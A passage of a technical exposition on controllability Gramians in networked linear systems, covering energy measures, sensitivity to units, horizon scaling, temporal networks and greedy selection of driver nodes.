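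The determinant measures the volume of the ellipsoid of states within reach of one unit of energy, which is proportional to √(det W) with a constant that depends only on n. (*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) gives this formula with an nth root, which is correct only for n = 2.) In a large network the determinant can be too small for a computer to store, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Ellipsoids of equal volume can have very different shapes. A system with eigenvalues of one million and one millionth has the same determinant as one with two eigenvalues of 1, but its hardest target takes a million times as much energy.

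The trace measures how strongly inputs disturb the system. If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the covariance matrix of the final state is W, so the trace is the average squared distance the state moves. Most of that movement can be along a few easy directions. In the table above, the trace barely changes as the link to node 2 disappears, even though node 2 becomes unreachable. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that n/tr(W) is only a lower bound on the average energy. They also found that choosing driver nodes to maximise the trace often gave a high worst-case energy.

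*Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) defends the trace. It points out that the other common measures all fall to zero with the smallest eigenvalue, and argues that large networks hardly need control in every direction. That is often true, but a large trace doesn't show that the directions that are easy to control are the ones someone needs.

The choice of measure also affects where inputs seem most useful. Sato (2026), in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design*, divided a fixed budget of input among the ten nodes of a directed network, once to maximise the determinant and once to minimise the average energy. Over a very long horizon, maximising the determinant gave one node 17 per cent of the budget, while minimising the average energy gave it 0.2 per cent. No other node influences this node and its value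 doesn't decay, so it is easy to move. Raising any eigenvalue by a tenth adds the same amount to the logarithm of the determinant, but the average energy falls noticeably only when a small eigenvalue rises, so giving more input to a node that is already easy to move reduces it very little.

### Rank and evenness

The rank of W is the number of independent directions that the inputs can reach at all. It equals n exactly when the system is controllable over the horizon. It misleads in the same way as Kalman's test, because an eigenvalue of 10^(−40) counts as much as an eigenvalue of 1. Motter describes a stricter version, the numerical rank, which counts only values above a threshold based on the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

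An energy budget could also set the threshold. In the halving chain of twenty nodes, a budget of 1,000 is enough to move the state one unit along any one of five axes, and one million is enough for any one of ten.

The condition number, λ_max/λ_min, measures how unequal the axes are. The halving and doubling chains have the same condition number but very different worst-case energies. A low condition number doesn't guarantee low energy. When both eigenvalues of a Gramian are 0.001, the condition number is 1, the lowest possible, but reaching any target at distance one takes 1,000 units of energy.

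The participation ratio, (tr W)²/tr(W²), is another measure of evenness. It is 1 if a single eigenvalue makes up the whole trace and n if all eigenvalues are equal. In the two-node network with a link of 0.1 it is 1.01, so the input acts almost entirely along one direction. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) uses it alongside the condition number to describe brain networks. Assif PK and colleagues propose its square root as a measure of how close the ellipsoid is to a ball, and note that it can distinguish between uncontrollable systems, while the determinant is zero for all of them. They prove that if the participation ratio is above a whole number d, the inputs can reach more than d dimensions. But the ratio can also be low for a controllable system, and it does not measure the overall amount of energy.

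Assif PK and colleagues show that, for a given trace, the worst-case energy, the average energy and the determinant are all optimal when the eigenvalues are equal and the ellipsoid is a ball. Whether it is a ball depends on the units used for each state variable.

### A change of units can reverse the ranking

Suppose two sets of inputs act on the same two variables. One set has the Gramian W1 = diag(10, 0.1), a matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The other has W2 = diag(1, 1).

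Now suppose an analyst measures the second variable in units ten times smaller, for example by recording an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. This multiplies every value of that variable by 10 and its diagonal entry in each Gramian by 10², or 100, so the two Gramians become diag(10, 10) and diag(1, 100).

| Measure | W1, old units | W2, old units | Better | W1, new units | W2, new units | Better |
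|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (higher is better) | 10.1 | 2 | W1 | 20 | 101 | W2 |
| Smallest eigenvalue (higher is better) | 0.1 | 1 | W2 | 10 | 1 | W1 |
| Trace of inverse (lower is better) | 10.1 | 2 | W2 | 0.2 | 1.01 | W1 |
| Determinant (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | Tie | 100 | 100 | Tie |

The condition number reverses too, from 100 against 1 to 1 against 100. Only the determinants and the ranks still tie.

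The new scale changes neither the system nor the inputs. With W1, raising the opinion by one point on the old scale takes 10 units of energy, and raising it by the equivalent ten points on the new scale takes 10²/10 = 10. But a distance of one is now a smaller change of opinion, so the worst-case and average energies are for a different set of targets.

A reversal is impossible if one ellipsoid lies inside the other. The inputs with the larger ellipsoid then never need more energy than the other inputs to reach a target, and they do at least as well on all four measures in the table, whatever the units. The ellipsoids of W1 and W2 cross, so W1 is better for some targets and W2 for others.

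### Why determinant ratios survive

Let the new state be x̃ = Sx, where S is any invertible matrix. For a simple change of units, S is diagonal and contains the conversion factors. Other choices of S replace the variables with mixtures, such as the sum and the difference of two prices. Substituting x = S⁻¹x̃ into the model gives

x̃(t+1) = SAS⁻¹ x̃(t) + SB u(t).

After k steps, a push has the effect (SAS⁻¹)^k SB = SA^kB. Every term of the Gramian therefore gains a factor S on the left and S′ on the right, and the new Gramian is

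W̃ = SWS′.

The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so det W̃ = (det S)² det W. The factor (det S)² depends only on the change of units and is the same for both sets of inputs. It cancels in the ratio:

det W̃1 / det W̃2 = det W1 / det W2.

In the example det S is 10, which is why both determinants rose from 1 to 100.

Changing units also leaves the energy needed to reach a specific target unchanged. In the new units the target is z̃ = Sz, and z̃′W̃⁻¹z̃ = z′S′(S′)⁻¹W⁻¹S⁻¹Sz = z′W⁻¹z. Units affect the ranking only when a measure treats all targets of size one as equally important.

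Physical energy sometimes provides a natural scale for comparing variables with different units. *From Controllability to Information* (2025) gives the Gramian of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, over an unlimited horizon. The entry for position is 1/(4ζω³) and the entry for velocity is 1/(4ζω), where ω is the natural frequency and ζ the damping. These entries have different units, so their sum, the trace, has no physical meaning. Multiplying position by ω puts both variables on the same energy scale, and both entries are then 1/(4ζω).

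No physical law sets a conversion between opinions, prices and laws. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) faced this problem in *Trajectory-Aware Node Contributions and the Limits of Static Controllability*, which models democracy, development and macroeconomic data. For a linear system that doesn't change over time, they measure a node's influence by the trace of the Gramian for an input at that node, which brain researchers call average controllability. They report that rescaling the variables can move one node's share of the total influence from a small minority to a large majority.

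They solve this by dividing each variable by its standard deviation and stating that choice. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) likewise requires empirical reports to state how they scale the variables. Standardising makes results reproducible, but it ties the unit to how much each variable happened to vary in the data. If a law hardly changed during the period, one standard deviation is a tiny change, and the law will seem easy to move.

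A ratio of determinants avoids this problem, but it still depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose the two systems in the example have a third, independent variable that nobody cares about, with a Gramian entry of 100 in one system and 1 in the other. Their determinants, which were equal, now have a ratio of 100 to 1. A determinant also means little by itself, because changing the units can give it any positive value.

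### The same criteria in the design of experiments

Statisticians face a similar choice when they plan experiments. Each measurement adds a term to an information matrix, whose inverse gives the variances and covariances of the estimates in a linear model. Each input likewise adds a term to the Gramian, whose inverse gives the control energies. A quantity whose estimate has high variance corresponds to a direction that takes a lot of energy to steer the state in.

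The standard criteria have letters for names, and *Optimal design of experiments via linear programming* (2015) and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) define them as follows:

| Criterion | What the statistician does | Counterpart in control |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | Maximises the determinant of the information matrix | Largest reachable volume |
| A-optimality | Minimises the sum of the variances | Lowest average energy |
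| E-optimality | Maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix | Lowest worst-case energy |

*Optimal subsampling designs* (2023) describes a family of criteria that connects all three. The family runs from the geometric mean of the control energy through the arithmetic mean to the maximum, giving increasing weight to the directions that require the most energy.

Statisticians have long known that a D-optimal design remains optimal under any linear change of the parameters, while designs optimal under other criteria generally do not. Sato proves the corresponding result for control and gives an example with two variables that do not influence each other and change only in response to inputs. Dividing the input budget equally between them minimises the average energy. Measuring the second variable in a unit ten times smaller changes the best split to 91 per cent for the first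 and 9 per cent for the second, but the split that maximises the determinant remains equal.

In practice, the choice of criterion sometimes matters less than this suggests. *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE* (2026) computed four designs for one system, each using a different criterion, and scored every design on all four. The smallest eigenvalue differed by only about 7 per cent between designs. The design meant to be A-optimal scored worse on the A-criterion than the E-optimal design, so the search had not found the true A-optimum.

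Experimenters who care about only some quantities can use a weighted criterion. *CVXSADes* (2024) includes tr(C′I⁻¹C), where I is the information matrix and C specifies the combinations of parameters that matter. Control theory has similar ways to omit unimportant targets or give them less weight.

### Counting only the outcomes that matter

The simplest way is to choose a list of outcomes, y = Cx, and ignore the rest of the state. Each row of C defines one outcome, which can be a single variable or a combination of variables, such as the average opinion in a group. The output Gramian is CWC′, and the minimum energy needed to bring the outcomes to y is y′(CWC′)⁻¹y.

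In the two-node network with a link of 0.1, moving the average of the two nodes by one unit takes 2.9 units of energy, because most of the change can happen in node 1. Moving node 2 while leaving node 1 free takes 100. An outcome such as the average can be controllable even when the whole system is not. In Lall's example, two nodes swap values and share one input, so they can never move apart. The average energy over all targets is therefore infinite, but raising the nodes' average by one unit in two steps takes half a unit of energy.

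With a single outcome, CWC′ is a number. The worst-case energy, the average energy and the two other summaries are then all the same, and a change of units can't alter the ranking of two systems. With several outcomes, such as average rent and support for a policy, the problem of units returns. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* also shows that restricting attention to target variables, as choosing outcomes does, can fundamentally change the best division of inputs.

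### Weighting the moves people want

A more flexible solution is to average the energy over the changes that people actually want. Sato (2026), in *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention*, starts from the displacement z, the difference between the desired final state and the state the system would reach without inputs. If z varies from case to case, let M be the mean of zz′. The expected energy is

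tr(W⁻¹M) = m′W⁻¹m + tr(W⁻¹ Cov(z)),

where m is the average displacement and Cov(z) is its covariance matrix. The analyst therefore needs only the means and covariances of the desired changes, not their full probability distribution. If every direction is equally likely and all displacements have size one, M is the identity divided by n and the formula gives the ordinary average energy.

This measure can rank W1 and W2. Suppose that each desired change is one unit, in the old units, along one of the two variables, and that a share p of the changes concerns the first. The expected energy is p/10 + 10(1 − p) with W1 and always 1 with W2, so W1 is better if p is above 10/11. The threshold is the same in the new units if the analyst converts M to SMS′ along with the Gramian, but leaving M as the identity matrix after changing the units would bring the problem back. *Optimal subsampling designs*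 states the same condition for weighted criteria in statistics.

Sato tested the measure on models of the brain networks of 88 people, each with 90 regions. The task was to move from a state associated with rest to one in which five selected regions were active. When Sato divided an input budget among all regions to minimise the expected energy, the same five regions received the largest shares on average. This is unsurprising, since the target was to activate those regions and the model allowed inputs to act on them directly. Across all regions, however, these shares had a correlation of −0.25 with the shares that minimise the ordinary average energy, which shows how strongly the ranking depends on the task.

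Somebody must therefore decide which changes count, how often people want them and how large they are. Energy grows with the square of the distance, so one change of ten units contributes as much as a hundred changes of one unit in the same direction. Sato says that the choice should reflect knowledge of the system and the purpose of the intervention. In a social system, people disagree about that purpose. A tenants' group may care mostly about rents and a political party about laws, and their priorities could lead them to rank W1 and W2 in opposite orders.

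The matrix M is also the same for opposite goals. A displacement z and its opposite, −z, give the same zz′, so a group that wants rents ten per cent below their expected course has the same M as a group that wants them ten per cent above it. The expected energy therefore measures how much effort it takes to move rents, regardless of direction.

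## How the time allowed changes the energy needed

Control energy depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps allowed. In the two-node network with a link of 0.1, moving node 2 by one unit takes 125 units of energy in two steps, 63.6 in three, 49.3 in four, and 42.2 with no limit on the number of steps. It is impossible in one step, because a push on node 1 takes two steps to reach node 2.

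### Why extra time never raises the energy

Each further step adds one more term to the Gramian:

W(T+1) = W(T) + A^T BB′(A′)^T.

Lengthening the horizon adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to the Gramian, so the ellipsoid of states reachable with one unit of energy can grow but never shrink. Lall uses this to prove that the minimum energy for a given target never rises with the horizon. A simpler argument is that a system at rest at zero stays there without any input, so a planner who gets extra time can wait and then use the old plan.

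The argument holds only if the system starts at rest. Otherwise, the system drifts while the planner waits, so the displacement z that the inputs must supply depends on the horizon, and a longer horizon can require more energy.

### One variable

The trade-off is easiest to see in a single variable that decays at rate a:

dx/dt = −ax + u.

The Gramian is a number, W = ∫ e^(−2at) dt from 0 to T, which equals (1 − e^(−2aT))/(2a). The energy needed to bring the variable from 0 to x is therefore

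x²/W = 2a x² / (1 − e^(−2aT)).

When T is short, 1 − e^(−2aT) is close to 2aT and the energy is close to x²/T, so halving the time roughly doubles the energy. As T grows, e^(−2aT) approaches zero and the energy levels off at 2a x².

The table gives the energy for x = 1 with a = 1. It also covers a neutral variable, which keeps its value (dx/dt = u), and a growing one (dx/dt = x + u):

| Horizon T | Decaying | Neutral | Growing |
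|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.00009 |

Over very short horizons, the three cases need almost the same energy because the variable has no time to change much on its own, but the energies differ more as the horizon grows. For the decaying variable, extending the horizon beyond T = 2 saves almost no energy. The effect of any early input would fade before the deadline, so the lowest-energy input stays small for most of the horizon and rises near the end. With T = 5, the input starts at 0.013 and ends at 2, and 86 per cent of the energy is used in the last unit of time.

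The growing variable amplifies early pushes, so the energy needed to move it from 0 to x, 2a x²/(e^(2aT) − 1), falls towards zero as T grows. In Lall's words, the input "just gives a little kick", and the instability then carries the variable to its target. Bringing the variable back from 1 to 0 takes exactly the energies in the "Decaying" column, which are never less than 2. A bank run may fit this pattern, since a rumour can start one but stopping it takes much more effort.

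### Short horizons and distant nodes

When the time allowed, T, is short, the energy needed grows as a power of 1/T, and that power depends on how many links separate the target from the inputs. In Sun and Motter's car example, node 1 is the speed and node 2 is the position. To move node 2 by one unit in time T, node 1 must average 1/T, which requires an input of around 1/T². Squaring the input and multiplying by the duration gives an energy proportional to 1/T³. The minimum is 3/T³ if node 1 can end at any value and 12/T³ if it must end at zero. Each further link multiplies the input by another 1/T and the energy by 1/T².

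A node k links from the nearest driver node needs energy proportional to 1/T^(2k+1), where T is the time allowed. Halving T doubles the energy for a driver node, multiplies it by 8 for a node one link away, and multiplies it by about 2,000 for a node five links away.

Seidman (1988), in *How violent are fast controls?*, proved the general law for the worst case. Let K be the smallest number for which the blocks B, AB, …, A^K B pass Kalman's test. As the horizon T shrinks, the size of the input needed for the hardest target grows as T^(−(K+1/2)), so the energy, its square, grows as T^(−(2K+1)). A sequel, *How violent are fast controls? II*, gives the exponent for any single target, which depends on how many of these blocks are needed to reach it. With one driver node and n nodes, K is n − 1, so in a twenty-node network, halving a short horizon multiplies the worst-case energy by 2^39, or about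 550 billion.

When every node is a driver node, K is zero and the steep rise in energy at short horizons disappears. Duan and colleagues find that the easiest and hardest targets then both need energy of about 1/T at these horizons. In their simulations of a 50-node scale-free network, driving 20 nodes was not enough to remove the steep rise.

### Scaling laws for networks

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, worked out how the energy changes with the horizon in an undirected network with one driver node. At short horizons, the energy for the easiest target falls as 1/T and that for the hardest target falls as a much higher power. At long horizons, everything depends on which modes decay and which grow. For a system that starts at rest:

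| Modes of the network | Energy for the easiest target | Energy for the hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| All decay | Levels off | Levels off |
| One neutral, the rest decay | Falls as 1/T | Levels off |
| Some decay, some grow | Falls exponentially | Levels off |
| One neutral, the rest grow | Falls exponentially | Falls as 1/T |
| All grow | Falls exponentially | Falls exponentially |

If even one mode decays, the worst-case energy does not approach zero, however much time is allowed. The short regime ends and the long one begins at about 1/(2|λ|), where λ is the growth or decay rate of the dominant mode. For the single variable with a = 1, this is T = 0.5, roughly where its energies start to flatten.

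The checks of the laws for the easiest target used calculated energies for scale-free and random networks of 500 nodes. In one case the theory predicted an exponential fall with exponent −4, and the fitted value was −3.99. The checks of the worst case used a network of only 20 nodes and moves back to zero instead of away from it. This reverses the roles of growing and decaying modes but leaves the short-horizon power unchanged. The energies followed a line with a slope of about −36, whichever node was driven, while Seidman's law gives −39 in the short-horizon limit. The difference may be because the computed horizons were not short enough or because rounding errors affected such tiny eigenvalues. All the energies came from the linear model, so these checks test only the approximations.

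### Slow modes are cheap if there is time

The floor of 2a x² is proportional to the decay rate, so a variable that decays ten times faster takes ten times the energy to move, given plenty of time. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, found the same pattern in networks. They generated random networks of 1,000 nodes in which they could set how fast the modes decayed or grew, and chose driver nodes at random. To measure the energy needed to move between any two states, they combined the two hard cases, which are reaching a state against modes that decay and returning to zero against modes that grow. Control took less energy when the modes were slower, whether measured by the smallest eigenvalue, the trace or the trace of the inverse, and for every number of driver nodes they tried.

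Modes that oscillate with little damping take little energy to steer for the same reason. Small pushes can send a child on a swing high because each push adds to the motion left from the last. In a model of the northern European power grid, Lindmark and Altafini varied the damping over four orders of magnitude and found that the control energy rose as damping increased. Anything that makes a system return to its usual course faster, as automated feedback can, therefore increases the energy needed to steer it elsewhere.

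These comparisons assume an unlimited horizon, which favours slow modes. With a = 0.1, 1 and 10, moving the single variable by one unit takes 0.2, 2 and 20 units of energy if there is no deadline. With a deadline of 0.1, it takes 10.1, 11.0 and 23.1 units, so the slowest system's advantage over the fastest falls from a hundredfold to about twofold. Getting within 1 per cent of the no-deadline minimum takes a time of about 2.3/a, which is longer for slower systems.

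An institution that has hardly changed in fifty years may be slow for either of two reasons, and its history alone doesn't show which. It may have a low decay rate, in which case a modest push would last, or it may respond very weakly to pushes, which corresponds to a small entry in B and so raises the energy needed.

Decay matters even more when inputs have a maximum size. If u can never exceed 1, the decaying variable cannot exceed 1/a, no matter how long the input lasts. Lindmark and Altafini cite the general result that, with bounded inputs, a controllable system can reach every state from zero only if no mode decays, and can return to zero from every state only if no mode grows.

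### Links that switch on and off

The matrix A has been constant so far, but in a social network, people talk to different people at different times. A temporal network represents this as a sequence of snapshots, each with its own A. In *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks*, Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2016) found that switching between snapshots makes control easier, even though a complete path from the input to a distant node may never exist at any one moment.

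Their simplest example is the star-shaped network, in which an input at the hub cannot set two leaves independently unless the links take turns being active. Suppose the hub holds only the latest input and the leaves keep what they receive. To raise leaf 1 by one unit without changing leaf 2, one sets the hub to 1 while the first link is active and to 0 while the second is, which takes one unit of energy.

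Researchers compared temporal networks with static versions that merge the snapshots, using the same driver nodes in both. In records of face-to-face conversations at a conference, the temporal network became controllable after 71 snapshots (about 20 hours), while the static version needed 185 merged snapshots. The temporal networks also needed less control energy, by more than 130 orders of magnitude in an artificial network with extremely short snapshots and by 274 orders of magnitude in a network of devices exchanging data packets. The researchers compare someone planning the control inputs to a sailor who raises the sails when the wind is favourable and lowers them when it isn't.

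Such numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of changing links. As the time horizon T becomes very short, the energy needed to steer a static network grows as a very high power of 1/T, because an input has to cross many links to reach every direction. If the links keep changing, crossing a single link leads in a different direction each time, and a few crossings may cover them all. So the ratio probably reflects mainly how impractical it is to steer the static network that fast. The planner also has to know the whole sequence of snapshots in advance to time the inputs, so a campaigner who doesn't know who will talk to whom next week can't use this method.

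Li, Cornelius and colleagues followed up with *Control energy scaling in temporal networks* (2017), which showed that the first and last snapshots largely determine how the energy changes with the length of the snapshots. If the system starts at rest, only the last snapshot matters, except that the earlier ones affect how fast the energy falls when the fall is exponential. They assumed each snapshot was controllable by itself.

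The benefit comes from differences between snapshots. If all the snapshots are identical, the calculation reduces to the ordinary Gramian. *Structural Sign Herdability in Temporally Switching Networks with Fixed Topology* (2025) likewise reports no gain from switching between networks with the same links and weights. It studies herdability, the ability to push every node's value into the positive range, which is a weaker goal than full control.

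### Reaching a state and holding it

The Gramian gives the energy needed to be at the target at time T, but not the energy needed to stay there afterward. To hold the decaying variable at x, the input has to cancel the decay, so u = ax and holding takes a²x² units of energy per unit of time. This is zero only for a neutral variable (a = 0). With a = 1, reaching 1 takes at least 2 units of energy, and holding it for 100 units of time takes another 100. With a = 0.1, reaching 1 takes at least 0.2, and holding it for the same period takes another 1.

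Bringing a variable to x on certain dates takes less energy than holding it there all the time. If the variable is at x now and has to be at x again after a time T, the minimum energy is 2a x² (1 − e^(−aT))/(1 + e^(−aT)). With a = 1, x = 1 and T = 5, this is 1.97, whereas holding the variable at x throughout takes 5. The plan that uses the least energy lets the variable decay and pushes it back just before the date. The minimum energy rises with T in this case because the system doesn't start at rest.

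A measure of steering capacity based only on reaching a state would therefore leave out the effort needed to stay there. If people can win a change in a law or a market practice but lack the resources to maintain it, that state will still be classed as reachable under the Gramian.

### Inputs that change only at intervals

The formulas assume that the planner can change the input at every moment, which voters and legislatures can't do. As a step towards the continuous case, Lall's notes analyze an input that stays constant over intervals of length h. The same method shows how much more energy is needed when the input can change only once per interval.

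If the input keeps one value for a whole interval h, the decaying variable ends at u(1 − e^(−ah))/a. Reaching x therefore takes u = ax/(1 − e^(−ah)), and the energy is h u². Dividing this by the energy for an input that can change continuously gives

(ah/2) × (1 + e^(−ah)) / (1 − e^(−ah)).

The ratio stays the same if the horizon contains many such intervals, so the penalty depends only on the decay rate times the time between revisions. For an input that people revise once every four years, with the target date at the end of a term:

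| Time constant of the variable (1/a) | Energy compared with continuous revision |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 2.1 times |
| 1 month | 24 times |
| 1 day | 730 times |

When the input can't change, the effects it produces during most of the term fade before the target date. An automated system that revises its input every minute needs almost no extra energy in any of these rows. So elections are at little disadvantage in steering something that changes over decades, like a housing stock, but at a severe disadvantage in steering prices or news feeds. Holding a variable against steady decay, however, takes the least energy with a constant input, which an election can supply as well as an algorithm can.

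Slow revision also limits how many things people can steer. Each setting of an input moves the final state along one direction, so d inputs set N times can move it in at most N × d independent directions. One input that voters reset at five successive elections can determine at most five independent outcomes in twenty years. An input reset daily is set more than 7,000 times over the same period, although many of the added directions may take too much energy to use.

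A delay before an input takes effect can also raise the energy needed. If the delay is d and the planner knows the target in advance, the horizon shrinks from T to T − d. With a = 1 and T = 1, a delay of 0.9 raises the energy from 2.31 to 11.0, and a delay of 1 makes the target unreachable. For an unexpected disturbance, the effect of delay depends on whether the system is stable. If the variable decays, the disturbance fades during the delay, so waiting takes no extra energy, though the variable is off target in the meantime. If the variable grows at rate a, the disturbance is e^(ad) times as large when the input arrives, and correcting it takes e^(2ad) times the energy. That is 7 times the energy for a delay of one time constant and 22,000 times for a delay of five.

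So a fair comparison has to calculate the human Gramian with the intervals and delays that people face. Treating a vote as a continuous input would greatly overstate what voters can do in a fast system. But legislatures can pass rules as well as fixed settings. For example, a law that ties pensions to prices changes the payments every year without another vote. Treating every law as a constant input would therefore understate what voters can do.

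## Choosing where to place inputs

The basic problem is to choose k of n possible input locations to optimize some measure of the Gramian. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Summers and colleagues, for example, wanted to place ten new direct-current links in a simplified model of the European power grid, and the 2,701 possible locations gave about 5.6 × 10^27 combinations.

The Gramian of several inputs together is the sum of their individual Gramians. The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so each input contributes a fixed amount to the trace, whatever the other inputs are. Summers and Lygeros conclude in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* that the best k inputs by this measure are the k with the highest individual traces.

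That ranking can leave a network uncontrollable. Lindmark and Altafini point out that a node with no incoming links has to be a driver node, since nothing else can move it. But a node's trace depends only on the paths that leave it, so a node without incoming links scores no higher than another node with the same outgoing links. The other measures avoid this mistake, but they are not additive, so sorting doesn't work for them.

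### Diminishing returns

A measure f of a set of inputs is submodular if an added input contributes less when more inputs are already present. Formally, if every input in S is also in a larger set S′, and s is in neither, then

f(S with s) − f(S) ≥ f(S′ with s) − f(S′).

The rank of the Gramian has diminishing returns as inputs are added. In a five-node version of the halving chain, an input at node 3 reaches nodes 3, 4 and 5, so it adds three directions when it is the only input. If node 1 already has an input, every direction is already reachable and the input at node 3 adds none.

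Summers and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the Gramian's determinant is also submodular. Adding a small amount εW_i to the Gramian W raises log det W by about ε tr(W⁻¹W_i). This gain shrinks as the Gramian grows, because the inverse W⁻¹ shrinks.

Submodularity matters because it helps guarantee the performance of greedy selection, a method that takes little computation. Greedy selection starts with no new inputs and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the measure most, until it has k of them. A theorem from 1978 shows that if the measure is submodular and adding an input never lowers it, the result achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible improvement. Summers and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for all such measures unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also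 be solved quickly.

The guarantee applies to the improvement in log det W over its starting value, which is minus infinity unless the existing inputs already make the system controllable. Because the 63 per cent is a share of a logarithm, the guaranteed share of the gain in the determinant itself can be much smaller. If the best choice would multiply the determinant by 22,000, the theorem guarantees only a factor of about 560.

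In practice greedy selection usually does far better. Summers and colleagues generated a random stable network of 25 nodes and compared the greedy choice of seven driver nodes with all 480,700 alternatives. The greedy choice beat 99.93 per cent of them. In 500 further networks it always beat at least 99.5 per cent.

### Greedy selection on a ring of four nodes

Greedy selection can still miss the best set, even in a small network. Suppose four nodes form a one-way ring with link weights of 0.4 from node 1 to node 2, 0.4 from 2 to 3, 0.2 from 3 to 4, and 0.3 from 4 back to 1. No node retains its value, and the horizon is four steps.

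A unit push on node 1 reaches node 2 at 0.4 of its size, node 3 at 0.16 and node 4 at 0.032. As in the halving chain, the Gramian is diagonal and contains the squares of these numbers:

W_1 = diag(1, 0.16, 0.0256, 0.001024)

W_2 = diag(0.000576, 1, 0.16, 0.0064)

W_3 = diag(0.0036, 0.000576, 1, 0.04)

W_4 = diag(0.09, 0.0144, 0.002304, 1)

Any one node makes the ring controllable. The determinants of the four matrices are 4.2, 0.59, 0.08 and 3.0 millionths, so greedy selection by determinant starts with node 1. Adding the matrices gives the values for every pair:

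| Driver nodes | Trace | Determinant | Average energy | Worst-case energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.35 | 0.0016 | 35 | 135 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.23 | 0.0068 | 8.1 | 24 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.29 | 0.0053 | 10.9 | 36 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.21 | 0.0002 | 66 | 239 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.27 | 0.0150 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.15 | 0.0015 | 20 | 67 |

Greedy selection picks node 1 first, because it is the best single driver node, and then adds node 3, which gives a determinant of 0.0068. The best pair, nodes 2 and 4, has a determinant more than twice as large, but greedy selection cannot reach it because it never drops node 1. Maximising the trace selects nodes 1 and 2, whose worst-case energy is twelve times that of nodes 2 and 4.

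Greedy selection by average or worst-case energy instead starts with node 4 and then adds node 2, which gives the best pair, even though these are the two measures for which the theorem fails.

### Where diminishing returns fail

The smallest eigenvalue is the simpler case, and it can show increasing rather than diminishing returns as inputs are added. Suppose the existing inputs give two unconnected nodes the Gramian diag(0.01, 0.01), and two new inputs are available, each of which would add 1 to a different diagonal entry. Adding either one alone leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 0.01 and the worst-case energy at 100. Adding the other as well raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1.01, so the entire gain comes with the second input. Summers and colleagues found the same behaviour in a connected three-node network.

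They also stated a theorem that average energy has diminishing returns, and other researchers built on it. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, showed that the theorem is wrong. Adding εW_i to the Gramian W lowers tr(W⁻¹) by about ε tr(W⁻²W_i), so the proof works only if W⁻² shrinks whenever W grows. W⁻¹ does shrink, but W⁻² may not, because a matrix can be smaller than another in every direction while its square is larger in some direction.

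The effect appears even with two unconnected nodes and a single time step. Node 1 has an input of strength 2 and node 2 an input of strength 1, so W = diag(4, 1) and the average energy is 0.625. Adding a shared input that pushes both nodes equally with strength 10 lowers the average energy by 0.42, to 0.203. If node 1 has a further input of strength 4 from the start, adding the shared input lowers the average energy by 0.47, from 0.525 to 0.052. The shared input is most useful for moving node 2, but it also moves node 1, and cancelling that movement takes less energy if node 1 has strong inputs of its own.

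Olshevsky's counterexamples include a stable six-node network with symmetric links in which each input acts on only one node. In the numerical examples, the violations of submodularity are 1 or 2 per cent of the saving. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) records the correction and lists as an open problem whether the size of these violations has a universal limit or depends on the system.

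Some guarantees survive. Summers and Kamgarpour (2017), in *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, use two numbers between 0 and 1. The submodularity ratio γ is 1 if returns always diminish and lower if they sometimes grow. The curvature α measures how far an input's contribution can fall as others join. Greedy selection then achieves at least

(1 − e^(−αγ))/α

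of the best possible value, which is 1 − 1/e again if both numbers are 1. Calculating γ and α exactly would take as long as trying every set, so Summers and Kamgarpour derive limits for them from the eigenvalues of the individual Gramians.

For the smallest eigenvalue, the limit is useful only if each input makes the network controllable by itself, which Summers and Kamgarpour call an unreasonable requirement for large sparse networks. The ring meets this requirement, and greedy selection finds the best pair of inputs there, but the formula guarantees only 0.06 per cent of the best smallest eigenvalue. For average energy, the limit is useful if some existing inputs already make the network controllable. But it contains the square of a ratio between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, so with a ratio of one in a thousand the guarantee is at most about one millionth of the best improvement.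 The values of γ and α that they estimated in examples were much more favourable than their limits.

*Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical System Control Using Sparse Inputs With Time-Varying Support* (2025) proves a similar approximate guarantee for average energy when the planner can choose only a few inputs to use at each step. The choice of measure may matter more than the guarantee. In 10,000 random networks, Summers and colleagues found that greedy selection by average energy produced, on average, a slightly larger smallest eigenvalue than greedy selection by the smallest eigenvalue itself.

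### Finding the fewest inputs

The reverse problem is to find the smallest set of driver nodes that makes a network controllable at all. The matching method of Liu, Slotine and Barabási quickly finds the smallest number of independent inputs, but it doesn't fix the link weights and lets one input act on many nodes. Finding the smallest number of nodes that need an input, for known weights, is much harder.

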